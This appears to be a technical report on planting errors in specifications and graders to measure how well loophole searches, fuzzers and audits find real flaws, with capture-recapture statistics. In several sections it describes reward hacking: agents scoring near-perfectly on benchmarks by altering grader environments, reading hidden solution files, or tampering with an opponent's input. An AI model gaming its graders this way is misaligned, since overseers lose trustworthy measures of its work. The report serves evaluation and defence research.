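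The estimate is sensitive to the overlap, especially when the overlap is small. In an example from *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, two testers find 20 and 25 errors. The estimated total is 125 if they have four errors in common, 100 if five and 83 if six. That paper recommends a modified formula, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, which has almost no bias if the samples are large enough. For the two searches it gives 39.8, so the correction barely changes the estimate.

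Shared blind spots are a bigger problem. Suppose there are 60 loopholes, but 20 of them involve a sensor that neither search manipulates. Among the other 40, the first search finds 75% and the second 60%, independently of each other. They find 30 and 24 loopholes, with 18 in common, so the estimate is 40. The 20 loopholes that neither search can find don't affect any of the three counts.

The estimate can also be too high. If one search specialises in timing and the other in damaged parcels, they will share few finds even if together they have found nearly everything. An overlap of nine instead of 18 would double the estimate to 80. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes a real case in which two programs extracted links from the same citation graph, one by looking for labels and the other for names. Only 21.4% of the citations by label also turned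 up by name. Authors need to use only one or the other, so the small overlap made the estimated total too high.

In software inspections, estimates are more often too low than too high. Briand and colleagues tested six estimators on NASA professionals' inspections of requirements documents with 15 to 29 known defects. The estimators generally underestimated the total, and none was satisfactory with fewer than four inspectors. With three, even the best estimator was typically 27% too low.

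They recommend the jackknife estimator, which allows some defects to be harder to find than others. It uses the number of inspectors who found each defect, because defects found by only one inspector suggest that everyone missed others. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam's *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* also found that the method underestimates the number of remaining faults, because software inspections do not fully meet its assumptions.

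This is a reason to use at least four loophole searches that work in different ways. Four copies of one language model with different random seeds would probably miss mostly the same loopholes.

Planted errors can be used to check whether two searches tend to miss the same errors. In the invented campaign, the two searches found 45 and 36 of the planted errors, with 35 in common. Capture–recapture would put the total at 45 × 36 / 35, or about 46, but the experimenter knows that it is 60. The two searches evidently miss many of the same errors, so their estimate for genuine loopholes is probably too low as well. Multiplying that estimate by 60/46 to correct it would be risky. Briand and colleagues tried to correct estimates using the errors from other inspections, and found that the approach had limitations both in theory and in their data.

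### When the search finds nothing genuine

If the search finds no genuine loopholes, Mills's formula gives an estimate of zero whether the search found 45 of the planted errors or only three, so the formula is useless here. It is better to ask how likely the search would have been to miss every genuine loophole if there were any.

If the search has a 75% chance of finding any given loophole, a single loophole will escape 25% of the time. If the chances are independent, two will both escape about 6% of the time, and three will all escape less than 2% of the time. Finding nothing is good evidence that there aren't three or more loopholes, but weak evidence that there isn't one. If genuine loopholes are harder to find than planted ones and the chance is only 30%, even eight will all escape about 6% of the time.

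Pfleeger gives a rule for the case where testers find every planted fault and no real ones. If they planted S faults, the confidence that the software has no faults is S/(S + 1). Ten planted faults give 91% confidence, and meeting a contract's 98% requirement takes 49.

The arithmetic is correct, but the 91% is the chance that the testers would have caught a real fault if it existed, not the chance that it doesn't exist. Suppose there is one real fault, exactly as easy to find as the ten planted ones. It is equally likely to be found in any position from first to eleventh, so the testers will find all ten planted faults before it one time in 11. The other ten times, or 91% of the time, they will find it sooner.

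To get from one to the other, the experimenter has to estimate how likely a loophole was beforehand. Suppose that 40% of similar specifications have had a loophole, and for simplicity never more than one. After a clean result from a search with a 75% detection rate, the probability falls to

0.4 × 0.25 / (0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6) = 14%.

If the search finds only 30% of genuine loopholes, the probability falls from 40% to just 32%.

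Another way to interpret a clean result is to estimate residual risk, which fuzzing research defines as the probability that the next input will reveal a bug when none has appeared so far. Böhme uses the Good–Turing estimator, which divides the number of things seen exactly once by the number of inputs to approximate the chance that the next input will show anything new. If every undiscovered bug would count as something new, that chance is also an upper limit on the chance of finding a bug.

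The image-processing library never crashed during Böhme's week of tests. After 12 hours, the fuzzer had reached 447 paths exactly once in 63.6 million inputs, so the next input had about a 7 in a million chance of revealing a new path. After a day, the chance was about 0.8 in a million.

An experimenter could do the same with a loophole search by sorting the robot's behaviours into kinds and counting the kinds that have occurred only once. The limit holds only if the sorting separates loopholes from harmless behaviour. If the experimenter sorts only by the robot's route, a delivery that crushes the parcel will look like an ordinary one.

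The estimate also assumes that the search generates behaviours in the same way throughout, which is false for searches that learn from feedback. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that the standard estimators substantially understate the risk for fuzzers of this type. The chance of finding a particular bug can rise as the fuzzer learns, so an engineer who relies on the estimate may stop far too early, when reaching the desired level of risk might take orders of magnitude longer.

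Other features of a program can make the estimate too high. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) give the example of a fuzzer whose hundredth run enters a rarely visited part of a program for the first time. The number of code blocks seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and dividing by 100 runs gives 10.21, an impossible probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one such block. There are three, so the estimate is 3%. In tests on eight real programs, their method's typical error was one fifth of the Good–Turing estimator's.

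Even an accurate estimate of residual risk applies only to what the search is likely to do next. An agent trained on the specification may behave quite differently. A loophole that turns up once in ten million random behaviours adds almost nothing to residual risk, but if it brings a reward and the agent discovers it during training, the agent may use it every time.

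## What seeding studies have found

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have planted errors in temporal-logic objectives for reinforcement learning, confirmed with a witness that each error opens a loophole, and reported what share of them an automated search found. Agrawal's experiment with 12 weakened program specifications has the closest design, but it covered ordinary programs and a single kind of error. The rest of the evidence comes from studies that planted errors somewhere else or graded something else.

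### Weakened objectives in reinforcement learning

Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, weakened temporal-logic objectives to find out whether a particular clause influences training. Bacchiani proves that weakening the clause, retraining the agent and comparing the two policies can fail to show this. If a policy satisfies the original formula with certainty, it also satisfies the weakened one with certainty, so it is optimal for both. Any difference between the trained policies may only reflect how the learner broke a tie.

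The same theorem limits a loophole search that only trains an agent on the mutant, because the agent gains nothing from a loophole when a harmless policy already earns full reward. A harmless policy can easily do so in a deterministic environment, where a plan that works once will always work.

Bacchiani also looked for usable weakenings in 173 published specifications. These contained 4,526 places to weaken, but only 631 (14%) passed a syntactic check. Most of the rest failed because the weakened formula matched one produced by weakening another part of the same specification. A loophole experiment can keep one mutant from each set of duplicates, so its yield should be higher than 14%, but the experimenter will still have to generate far more mutants than they can use.

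Bacchiani also found that, on two published grid-world tasks, learners rewarded only for satisfying the formula by the end of an episode failed to learn to satisfy it in all 39 runs, including some checks of up to two million episodes. With extra reward for getting closer to satisfying the formula, all 39 runs succeeded. A learner that cannot satisfy a mutant φ′ cannot exploit a loophole in it, so the experimenter should record whether the trained agent satisfies φ′ at all, and count a failure to do so separately from a policy that satisfies φ′ harmlessly.

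### Faults in GPU kernels

The most useful related study is by Du and colleagues, whose fault-counting method served as a model at the start of this report. KernelBench tests how well language models write GPU kernels. Its official check runs each kernel on five sets of random inputs and compares the output with a reference program's. Developers also use the result as a training reward, so a language model can learn to exploit whatever the check misses.

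A language model wrote correct kernels for 188 problems, and fixed rules then altered them one place at a time, producing 10,303 altered kernels. Of these, 1,594 did not compile and 456 were duplicates or equivalent to the original. Of the remaining 8,253, 7,384 had a witness showing that they were faulty. The official check missed 1,248 of those 7,384, or 16.9%.

| Kind of fault | Faults with a witness | Missed | Example |
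|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 3,349 | 8.7% | A plus becomes a minus |
| Indexing | 749 | 14.4% | The kernel swaps two axes |
| Semantic | 858 | 14.9% | A tie goes to the last maximum, not the first |
| Boundary | 1,735 | 22.9% | A loop skips the last row |
| Synchronisation | 400 | 27.8% | Threads no longer wait for one another |
| Precision | 271 | 78.6% | The kernel adds up numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 |

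Arithmetic faults make up almost half the total, so the overall figure mostly reflects the faults that the check catches most often. If the six kinds were weighted equally, the miss rate would be 28%.

Du and colleagues attribute many of the misses to the check's tolerance and inputs. The check accepts errors of up to 0.01 plus 1% of the correct value. One problem applies softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, to 393,216 numbers. The average share is about 0.0000025, so a kernel that returns only zeros passes. The official inputs all lie between 0 and 1, so a kernel that should replace negative numbers with zero but skips that step still gives the correct output, no matter how many inputs the check draws.

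Plain LTL has no tolerance problem, because a trace either satisfies a formula or doesn't, but it does have a version of the input problem. If a search always starts the warehouse robot with a full battery and every run ends before the battery gets low, more runs will not reveal a loophole that requires a low battery.

The study's main text counts 124 rules, but its appendix lists 120 and includes an unresolved note to reconcile the two. The discrepancy hardly affects the results, since only 96 rules produced a fault with a witness, but anyone repeating the experiment should work from the released rule files instead of the published count.

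### Auditing improved checks

Other researchers had already noticed that the KernelBench check was weak and had proposed replacements, but without a large set of known faults, they could not tell how much each change helped. The KernelBench-Verified project, for example, added four hidden sets of inputs and made the tolerance ten times tighter. Du and colleagues found that these changes raised the detection rate by 8.5 percentage points, 4.0 from the inputs and 4.5 from the tolerance.

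All four new inputs were rescaled versions of the originals, multiplied by 1, 3, 0.01 or −1, and none changed the size or shape of the data. Some boundary faults appear only when the data does not divide evenly into blocks, so adding more rescaled inputs would not expose them.

Du and colleagues also reconstructed a fuzzer from another team's published description. The fuzzer caught 86.2% of the faults, but it rejected correct kernels 107 times because some of its inputs were so large that harmless rounding differences exceeded the tolerance. Du and colleagues therefore discard any input on which a correct kernel fails. In a loophole experiment, the program that checks reported loopholes similarly removes false alarms. The experimenter should publish the number of rejected reports next to the detection rate, because a search can raise its rate by reporting almost everything.

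In an early version of the audit, Du and colleagues guessed one of KernelBench-Verified's input settings and saw correct kernels fail, which at first looked like evidence against the other team's check. The published setting caused no such failures. Loophole experiments could repeat this mistake, so an experimenter comparing searches should run each one with its developers' own settings.

Du and colleagues also ran a small test of whether their planted faults were realistic. They asked a language model to write fast kernels for 60 problems, without showing it their list of fault types. Three kernels were wrong. One did not compile, and the errors in the other two fitted the list. Two kernels are too few to settle whether the list is realistic, because both would fit it a quarter of the time even if it covered only half of all real bugs.

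### Tuning a search on planted errors

Du and colleagues recorded which inputs exposed which faults, then used the results to build a better check. For each problem, they repeatedly picked the input that exposed the most remaining faults. In a held-out test, they split each problem's faults in half, chose inputs using one half and scored them on the other.

| Inputs per problem | Detection rate, all faults | Detection rate, held-out faults |
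|---|---|---|
| 1 chosen | 87.1% | 84.5% |
| 2 chosen | 98.0% | 94.8% |
| 3 chosen | 99.5% | 96.4% |
| 5 chosen | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| 5 random (official check) | 83.1% | 82.9% |

The rates for all faults are too high because the researchers chose the inputs for their ability to expose those same faults. They also counted a fault only if some available input exposed it, so choosing enough inputs guaranteed a perfect score. On held-out faults, the rate for two inputs drops from 98.0% to 94.8%. The rate for the official random inputs, which were not chosen based on the faults, barely changes.

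That drop of about three points measures overfitting. Going from three inputs to five raises the score on all faults to 100% but adds only 0.2 points on the held-out faults, so the last two inputs mostly fit individual faults.

A loophole search can overfit in the same way. Suppose a developer keeps revising a language-model agent's prompt until the agent finds every loophole in a set of 60 mutants. Some revisions will help in general, such as a reminder to check what happens after the first request. Others will help with only one mutant, such as a hint to look at the charging dock. Both kinds raise the score on the 60 mutants, so the developer can tell them apart only by testing the agent on new mutants.

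The held-out test was also fairly easy because both halves of the faults came from applying the same rules to the same kernels. Inputs suited to those rules would do well on both halves. A prompt tuned on missing "always" operators will probably find new errors of that kind, but it may not help find a wrong time limit. A harder test would reserve an entire mutation operator and new reference specifications only for grading. This would show whether the search has improved at finding loopholes or only at undoing familiar edits.

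What a developer learns from the planted errors matters too. Du and colleagues took 1,154 faults that had survived the official check and asked a language model to write inputs that would expose them. They varied what the model knew:

| What the generator had | Share of faults exposed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random fuzzing, no language model) | 21.6% |
| A warning that tests may miss subtle bugs | 42.9% |
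| A list of fault types and safe input sizes | 61.0% |
| Examples of the faults themselves | 57.3% |

Du and colleagues conclude that general knowledge of fault types helps more than concrete examples, because a model that sees ten faults fits its inputs to those ten. That is plausible, but the comparison was not on equal terms. The model with the list of fault types scored 61.0%, but it produced more sets of inputs per problem. The model with examples scored 57.3%, which leaves out 62 faults because of crashes. Including them would put its rate between 54.2% and 59.6%, so the crashes alone cannot explain the difference, but the extra attempts might.

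The safer conclusion is that a short description of common errors helps a loophole search at least about as much as examples of the errors do. A developer can therefore give the search the advice that authors often forget an "always" or leave the start of a trace unconstrained, without showing it any of the mutants. This is a legitimate improvement if the search will be given the same advice in real use. The report should still disclose the advice, because a search given the list of planted error types has an advantage in finding those types.

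Hill (2026), in *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, describes a perfect score alongside a real flaw. Hill had written a program that verifies the evidence behind published results. To measure how well the tests covered the program, Hill disabled its refusals one at a time and checked whether any test detected the change. The tests detected 37 of the 112 changes.

Repairing four flaws that Hill had found by hand changed the score to 39 of 119 but did not improve the result on the original 112 refusals. Writing tests for the refusals then raised the score to 112 of 119, and eventually to 100% of a larger set. Hill acknowledges that this rise was partly guaranteed, because the new tests targeted the refusals that had gone unnoticed.

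An outside auditor then found another case in which the version with the perfect score accepted evidence it should have refused. The proposed repair adds two refusals the program never had. Disabling existing refusals cannot simulate the absence of one that nobody wrote. Likewise, deleting conjuncts from a reference specification cannot simulate the omission of a requirement its author never thought of. Hill's study covers a single program and its author did the measuring, but one case is enough to show that a perfect score does not rule out a real flaw.

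Automated training makes overfitting more likely than hand-tuning does. *SpecRL* (2026) describes a system that trains a language model to write Dafny specifications and rewards it for the share of planted wrong outputs that its specification rejects. A separately prompted model generates those outputs, targeting boundary cases and off-by-one errors. Developers could train a loophole search on its detection rate in the same way, but over thousands of updates the search could pick up regularities in the mutants that no developer would notice. They would need to keep the grading mutants out of the reward and have a large supply of new mutants for training.

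### Faults in and around formal specifications

Several studies concern formal specifications directly, but most of them grade the specification, not a search. Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, in *IronSpec* (2024), mutate the specification. Their tool starts with a Dafny specification and a program that provably meets it, and applies nine mutation operators. Three filters then remove:

- mutants that are equivalent to the original or weaker than it;
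- mutants that make the specification vacuous, so that any program would pass;
- mutants that the program does not provably meet.

A mutant that passes all three filters requires something that the original specification does not, and the program still satisfies it. This suggests that the original requires too little. An experimenter studying loopholes can reuse the tool's comparison of formulas, but has to keep many of the mutants that the first filter discards.

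Goldweber and colleagues tested six real verified systems and found ten specification bugs, all of which the systems' authors confirmed. Mutation gave the first hint for only two. One of these, which the system's authors already knew about, was in a file server whose specification allowed it to answer every request with an error. Five bugs came from an automatic check for inputs and outputs that the specification fails to constrain. Two of these were in an encryption library from Amazon Web Services, where the specification let a function return a single zero byte regardless of its input.

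The other three bugs were in a blockchain protocol. The researchers credit hand-written proofs about particular inputs and outputs with finding them, but also say that surviving mutants led them to suspect that part of the specification, so mutation may have helped. They classed those mutants as false alarms. Of the 61 mutants that survived the filters, they classed 13 as false alarms, 11 of them from this protocol.

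The protocol also shows how real errors can hide one another. Its attacker model was too restrictive in one place and too permissive in two others, but the safety proof succeeded until the researchers removed the restriction. Planting only the permissive errors, one per copy, would not reveal this interaction, which is another reason to add a few mutants with two errors.

In a smaller experiment, Goldweber and colleagues planted ten bugs in the specification of a sorting program and checked which ones 21 hand-written proofs exposed. Together, the proofs exposed all ten, though two proofs exposed none. This is close to a loophole experiment, with people in place of an automated search. However, the same team planted the bugs and wrote the proofs, so the result is little evidence of how well people or an automated search would find unfamiliar errors.

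Amaral and Mendes mutate the program and leave the specification unchanged. Their tool has 40 mutation operators, 30 from existing tools and 10 that they derived from past fixes to Dafny programs. It generated 118,458 mutants of 794 programs. On average, a program's specification caught 82% of its mutants.

One person then spent about eight hours inspecting 284 mutants that the specifications had not caught. Of these, 157 were equivalent to the original program, 77 exposed weak specifications, and 50 remained unclear. Together, the 77 exposed only five weak specifications, three of which other researchers had already found. Among mutants with a clear verdict, the specifications caught 67% of those produced by operators based on past corrections and 73% of those produced by established operators.

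Cordy, Lazreg and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Strengthening Formal Specifications with Mutation Model Checking*, tested specifications written in linear temporal logic (LTL). They made random changes to models of two systems and used a model checker to see whether each changed model still satisfied its specification. About 61% of the changed models of a mine pump violated its specification, which had 12 formulas. For a software framework used in an experiment at CERN, about 40% violated the specification, which had 17 formulas.

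Some formulas contributed little. Two of the mine pump formulas caught no mutants, and eight of the CERN framework's each caught 21.9%. The best single CERN formula caught 36.4% and all 17 together caught 39.8%, so the other 16 added about three percentage points. The true detection rates are probably higher than reported, because the researchers removed only some of the equivalent mutants. The counts also contain a small error, since the paper gives 88 and 406 mutants but its percentages fit totals of 96 and 407.

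Before a loophole experiment begins, it can help to mutate the system instead of the specification. If a faulty system still satisfies the reference specification, the specification may contain a genuine loophole. An experimenter could disable parts of the warehouse robot's controller one at a time, check which faulty versions still satisfy φ, and correct φ before planting any errors. An uncorrected specification may be too weak for the experiment. In Tan's training logs, for instance, one specification for a packing problem required only that the answer not be negative. Deleting a condition from such a formula would hardly open a loophole, because the formula already permits almost everything.

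### Fuzzers, test generators and other graders

Fuzzers resemble loophole searches because both generate behaviours in the hope of finding a bad one. *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* found that popular fuzzers detect only a small percentage of mutants. It suggests that fuzzers could improve by running faulty code in ways that trigger the fault and by noticing failures other than crashes. For a loophole search, comparing the detection rate with the recognised detection rate shows whether triggering or noticing needs work.

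The same study tested several mutations together because running a fuzzer separately on each one takes a huge amount of computation. Loophole experiments have a similar problem, since testing 240 mutants with five random seeds each, at ten hours per run, takes 12,000 hours of computation. Saving every behaviour that the search submits and checking it against all the other mutants is a safer way to reduce computation than combining several planted errors in one specification, and evaluating a formula on a stored trace is quick. These extra matches do not count towards the detection rate, but they show which mutants the same behaviours expose.

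Mutants can only rank searches if some searches find them and others don't. *muPRL* (2024) creates mutants of programs that train reinforcement learners. Its developers analysed 2,787 posts about real faults, derived 15 mutation operators and implemented eight. In four environments, the resulting mutants distinguished strong test generators from weak ones and were substantially more sensitive than an earlier tool's mutants. For a loophole experiment, a pilot run with one weak and one strong search would show whether the planted errors distinguish between them.

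Hill describes a study by Delcourt and colleagues that tested whether planted defects rank graders the same way human judgement does. The researchers planted 547 defects in software design diagrams and gave the diagrams to six configurations of language-model graders, which detected 82.4% of the defects overall. The ranking by detected defects agreed with a separate manual study on 11 of the 15 pairs of configurations, while guessing would get seven or eight right. Planted defects can therefore rank graders roughly, but not reliably enough to distinguish those that perform similarly.

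How searches rank can also depend on which errors the experimenter plants. In Roth and colleagues' text games, Grok 4.1 Fast read the hidden solution file in 56.3% of trajectories and never tampered with its opponent's input. Gemini 3.1 Pro read the file in 7.2% and tampered in 31.4%. The models had not been asked to look for loopholes, but the reversal in their ranking is a good reason to compare searches separately on each kind of error.

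### How much the score can vary

Du and colleagues' data also suggest how many reference specifications a loophole experiment needs. The official check missed about 10% of the faults in a typical kernel problem, but between 40% and 73% in the worst ones. When the researchers repeatedly drew ten problems at random, the miss rate ranged from 8% to 29% in the middle 90% of the draws. The median problem had 37 mutants, so ten problems would typically have supplied hundreds of faults and still given a poor estimate. If loophole searches vary as much from one specification to the next, adding specifications will improve the estimate more than adding mutants to existing ones.

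How a study treats mutants without a witness can matter even more. Across 48 complete neural networks, the official check missed 17.3% of the faults that had a witness. Counting every mutant that behaved differently from the original would have raised the miss rate to 43.0%. The gap is wide because the researchers searched only briefly for witnesses at that scale. For the smaller kernels, where they searched more thoroughly, the two figures were 16.9% and 25.7%. A loophole experiment in a large simulator will probably resemble the neural networks, so its report should also include how thoroughly the experimenter searched for witnesses.

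Amaral and Mendes's 82% gives every program equal weight, however many mutants it has. If every mutant with a clear verdict counts equally, their specifications caught 72%. For a loophole search, the average over specifications estimates how well the search will do on a new specification, while the average over mutants gives more weight to long formulas, which have more places to plant an error.

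## Whether planted errors resemble real ones

A detection rate on planted errors is useful only if the search would do about as well on accidental ones. Researchers have studied whether this is true for programs since at least 2005. They have paid much less attention to specifications, but in 2026 several teams audited the programs that grade AI agents. These graders are specifications written as code, because they determine which results count as acceptable, and their flaws were not planted.

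### Why small errors might be enough

The argument for planting small errors rests on the competent programmer hypothesis, that programmers write nearly correct programs, and the coupling effect, that tests which catch simple faults also catch most complex ones. For specifications, a similar effect follows logically when every error loosens the formula.

Let φ be the reference, φ_A the mutant with error A, and φ_AB the version with errors A and B. If B only loosens the formula, φ_A implies φ_AB. A loophole in φ_A satisfies φ_A and violates φ, so it also satisfies φ_AB and remains a loophole. Adding B therefore never closes a loophole that A opened. If the delivery robot's specification omits both the ban on damaged parcels and the G in the door clause, the robot can still crush a parcel, just as it could if only the ban were missing.

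This guarantee covers only which loopholes exist. A new search on the formula with both errors may look in different places, although it has at least as many loopholes to find. The guarantee fails if one of the errors tightens the formula, and it doesn't cover mistakes that aren't combinations of the planted kinds.

Errors planted in programs often don't resemble real ones. In 2014, Gopinath, Jensen and Groce examined bug fixes in a large random sample of projects in four programming languages. The typical fault involved only three or four tokens (names, numbers or symbols), which fits the competent programmer hypothesis, but it seldom matched a standard mutation operator (a rule for planting errors). Mutants, the programs with planted errors, can still be useful if the tests that catch them also catch real faults, which the next studies measured.

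### Mutants and real faults in programs

Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, compared how often tests detected planted and real faults. Their main program was Space, about 5,900 lines of C from the European Space Agency, with 38 real faults that developers had corrected during testing and use. They planted faults to make mutants, using four simple operators such as deleting a statement or negating a condition, then drew 5,000 random test suites of 100 tests each. On average, a suite detected 75% of the mutants and 77% of the real faults.

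They also tested seven much smaller programs in which ten people had planted faults by hand, trying to make them realistic. The suites detected a smaller share of the planted faults than of the mutants. The gap ranged from 6 to 34 percentage points and averaged 22.

The way the hand-planted faults were selected explains much of this. Their creators discarded about 38% of the candidates because too many tests detected them, and another 18% because they were too hard to detect. An experimenter who plants loopholes and drops the ones that look too easy will introduce the same bias and get a detection rate that is too low. Andrews and colleagues suggest that researchers who want hard faults should generate mutants and exclude the easy ones by a stated rule, so that others can repeat the selection.

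The match on Space is encouraging, but it comes from one program and holds only on average. Individual test suites detected between 53% and 97% of the real faults, compared with between 65% and 82% of the mutants.

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, ran a larger study with 357 real faults from five open-source Java programs and 230,000 mutants. To test for coupling, they reconstructed what happens when a developer discovers a fault and adds a test for it. For each fault, they compared a test suite with and without the one test that exposes it. If the mutants are a good substitute for that fault, the added test should also detect at least one mutant that the old suite missed.

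It did so for 262 of the 357 faults (73%), partly because the new tests reached more code. Tests that ran statements no earlier test had run killed 28 additional mutants on average, and 94% of these tests killed at least one. Tests that covered no new statements killed two more on average, and only 59% killed any. Coupling was therefore much weaker for bugs in code that the old tests already ran.

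No mutant stood in for the other 95 faults. Just and colleagues inspected each one and concluded that 25 needed a stronger version of an existing operator. In 12 of these cases the tool would have had to delete a statement such as "return" or "break", which mutation tools usually don't do. Another seven faults needed a new operator. For the remaining 63, or 18% of all the faults, no obvious operator would have helped.

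They also generated 35,141 test suites automatically and found that suites with higher mutation scores were more likely to detect the real faults. This relationship was statistically significant and stronger than the one between code coverage and fault detection. But the average suite size ranged from 21 tests for one generator setting to about 48,000 for another. Larger suites tend to detect more mutants and more real faults, so size alone may explain part of the correlation. Researchers still disagree about how well mutation scores predict whether a suite will detect real faults.

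Results from fuzzers, which resemble loophole searches more than fixed test suites do, are less encouraging. LAVA, a tool from 2016, automatically injects bugs into programs, and each bug is triggered when certain input bytes have a chosen value. In 2021, Bundt and colleagues ran eight fuzzers on programs with bugs injected in this way, using more than 80 years of processor time. The programs also contained 50 known vulnerabilities that nobody had planted, and the fuzzers found none of them. The injected bugs tended to lie much closer to the main path that a fuzzer explores.

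Planted faults have been about as easy to find as real ones in Space and much easier in the fuzzing experiments. Whether a loophole experiment resembles Space or the fuzzing experiments will depend on where the errors are planted. For example, an error in the warehouse robot's delivery clause matters in almost every run, while one in a clause about low batteries matters only when a battery runs down. If an experimenter plants mostly errors of the first kind and specification writers make mostly errors of the second, the measured detection rate will be too high for real errors.

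### Errors modelled on people's mistakes

One response is to copy real mistakes instead of inventing them. The best evidence that this helps is the study of conceptual mutants by Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2024). In it, mutants based on students' mistakes outperformed those that experts had refined for years.

The students had to write examples of what a function should return, and many did so before writing the function. Some claimed that the median of the list 1, 3, 2 is 3, because they took the middle item without sorting the list first. Each wrong example was evidence of a misunderstanding. An earlier study by the same group had found that the experts' mutants did not cover most misunderstandings. This fits a long-standing finding that experts are poor at guessing what learners will find difficult.

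The researchers built their new mutants from one year's examples and compared them with the course staff's latest set using examples from another year. This guards against the overfitting described earlier, because the researchers could not have tailored the mutants to the students used for the comparison. On one of the three assignments, another teaching tool had left fewer wrong examples to learn from, but the new mutants still did better than the staff's.

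The study also shows why a planted error should share a real error's cause, not just resemble its wording. Two experts spent a month sorting 277 wrong examples by the misunderstanding behind each one. Software that grouped examples by textual similarity agreed poorly with the experts, scoring between 0.12 and 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement. "The median of 1 and 2 is 1" and "the median of 1 and 2 is 2" differ by one character but come from different misunderstandings. This is a reason for caution about the machine-learning tools described in *Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults in Mutation Testing* (Ojdanic, Garg and colleagues, 2023), which plant faults that look like real ones.

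Nobody appears to have run the corresponding comparison for temporal logic, so it is only a reasonable guess that semantic mutants, which imitate misconceptions about LTL, predict success on real errors better than syntactic ones do. The surveys of LTL errors are also limited as a source of planted errors, because they could reveal mistakes in translating a given sentence but not requirements that an author did not think of.

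### Real flaws in the graders of AI agents

Graders for AI agents are a good place to look for such omissions. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) tested the graders of two benchmarks in which agents operate everyday apps or fill in business forms. Abrich edited runs that did the task correctly and checked whether the graders detected the changes. Some edits removed part of the work or introduced a wrong value. Others left the task complete but added a change nobody had asked for, such as a duplicate payment request.

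The graders rejected 252 of the 261 runs with missing or altered work, and the other nine were harmless because the omitted field already had the right default value. But the graders accepted 42 of the 51 runs in which an independent check confirmed an unrequested change. An auditor who had tried only omissions and wrong values would have found no fault in either grader.

A frame condition is a requirement that everything else stay the same. Authors easily forget it because the task describes only what should happen. Abrich wrote the edits after reading the graders' code, so the contrast partly reflects where Abrich chose to look. The counts also don't measure how often agents make such changes. Agents do make them, though, as 29 failed runs in the first benchmark's own baseline results had issued the same payment request twice.

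In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) audited the official graders of six benchmarks and found that most flaws let bad work through. In Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks, a language model read the graders for 82 tasks and reported suspected flaws, and a second model tried to refute each report. Of the 158 suspected flaws that survived, 91 made the grader too lenient, 29 made it too strict, and 19 were missing checks that the task required. One grader compared five totals from a data-processing task without checking which customer each transaction belonged to. The team then ran counterexamples to test as many of the reports as it could, and confirmed flaws in 27 of the 82 tasks.

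That helps loophole experiments, since leniency opens loopholes, but the pattern isn't universal. Zhang and colleagues cite a screening of 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, in which 93 developers flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might reject a valid solution. Graders written by language models also tend to be too strict. On one benchmark of command-line tasks, graders produced by the team's own system accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. If a language model writes the specification, more of its real errors may forbid too much, and planting only errors that open loopholes would then exaggerate how many loopholes to expect.

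Many of the most damaging flaws lie outside the individual checks. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, which uses a coding agent to audit benchmarks. It reported 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and obtained nearly perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. In most cases, one design mistake exposed almost every task, typically because the agent could alter the grader's environment or the grader relied on output that the agent could change.

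The next table sorts the flaws from these audits by whether an edit to a formula could imitate them.

| Type of flaw | Equivalent for the delivery robot | Edit that imitates it |
|---|---|---|
| The grader omits a required check | Nothing forbids damaging the parcel | Delete a conjunct |
| The grader ignores unrequested changes | The robot may knock over other parcels on the way | Delete a frame condition, if the reference has one |
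| The check is too loose | Arriving anywhere in the building counts as delivery | Replace a condition with a weaker one |
| The grader trusts something the agent controls | The robot can set "delivered" itself | None |
| The agent can read the answers | The robot can read the recipient's door code | None |

The last two types are errors in the environment or in how it reports what happened. A perfect formula would not prevent them, and a detection rate based on faulty formulas does not measure how well a search finds them. To measure that, an experimenter has to plant flaws in the simulator too, as the hack-verifiable games do, and report the results separately.

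### How natural flaws behave in training

Real flaws may also differ from planted ones in what happens when a model trains on them. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied this with MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with about three tests each. Another project had generated about 105 extra tests per exercise. Zhang trained a small model with the original tests as the reward and, separately, with the extra tests, using five random seeds for each. The main analyses were preregistered.

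The original tests rewarded many programs that failed the extra ones, but this did little harm. After 400 steps, the copy trained on the original tests was 0.2 percentage points worse on new exercises, and Zhang could rule out a gap of more than about 0.75 points. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests stayed at roughly 15% throughout. Untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program, so training appears to have preserved existing mistakes without teaching the model to exploit the tests.

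The planted "python" reward, by contrast, ruined a similarly small model's arithmetic. Both flaws were persistent, meaning they rewarded the same wrong answer every time. But the planted one rewarded a single easy behaviour on every problem, while each gap in the MBPP tests accepted particular wrong programs for a particular exercise. This difference may explain the results, though the tasks differed too. If it does, a set of mutants that can all be exploited in the same way would make a search based on reinforcement learning look better than it would on the scattered flaws that authors leave by accident.

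Zhang also found that a search that used little compute before training could predict where the flaws would matter. For each exercise, Zhang took 16 programs from the untrained model and measured how many of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. The results closely matched where training later rewarded failing programs (rank correlation 0.80, with 1 being a perfect match). On exercises the search had flagged, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

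Not all of these failures were real errors. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests and judged that 47.6% were definitely wrong, with an uncertainty range of 36% to 61%. Many others failed because an extra test was faulty, used an invalid input or required an unstated convention. The estimate fell from an initial 68.8% as the judging rules became more careful. If nobody has checked a collection of "real" loopholes, half of them could easily be false alarms.

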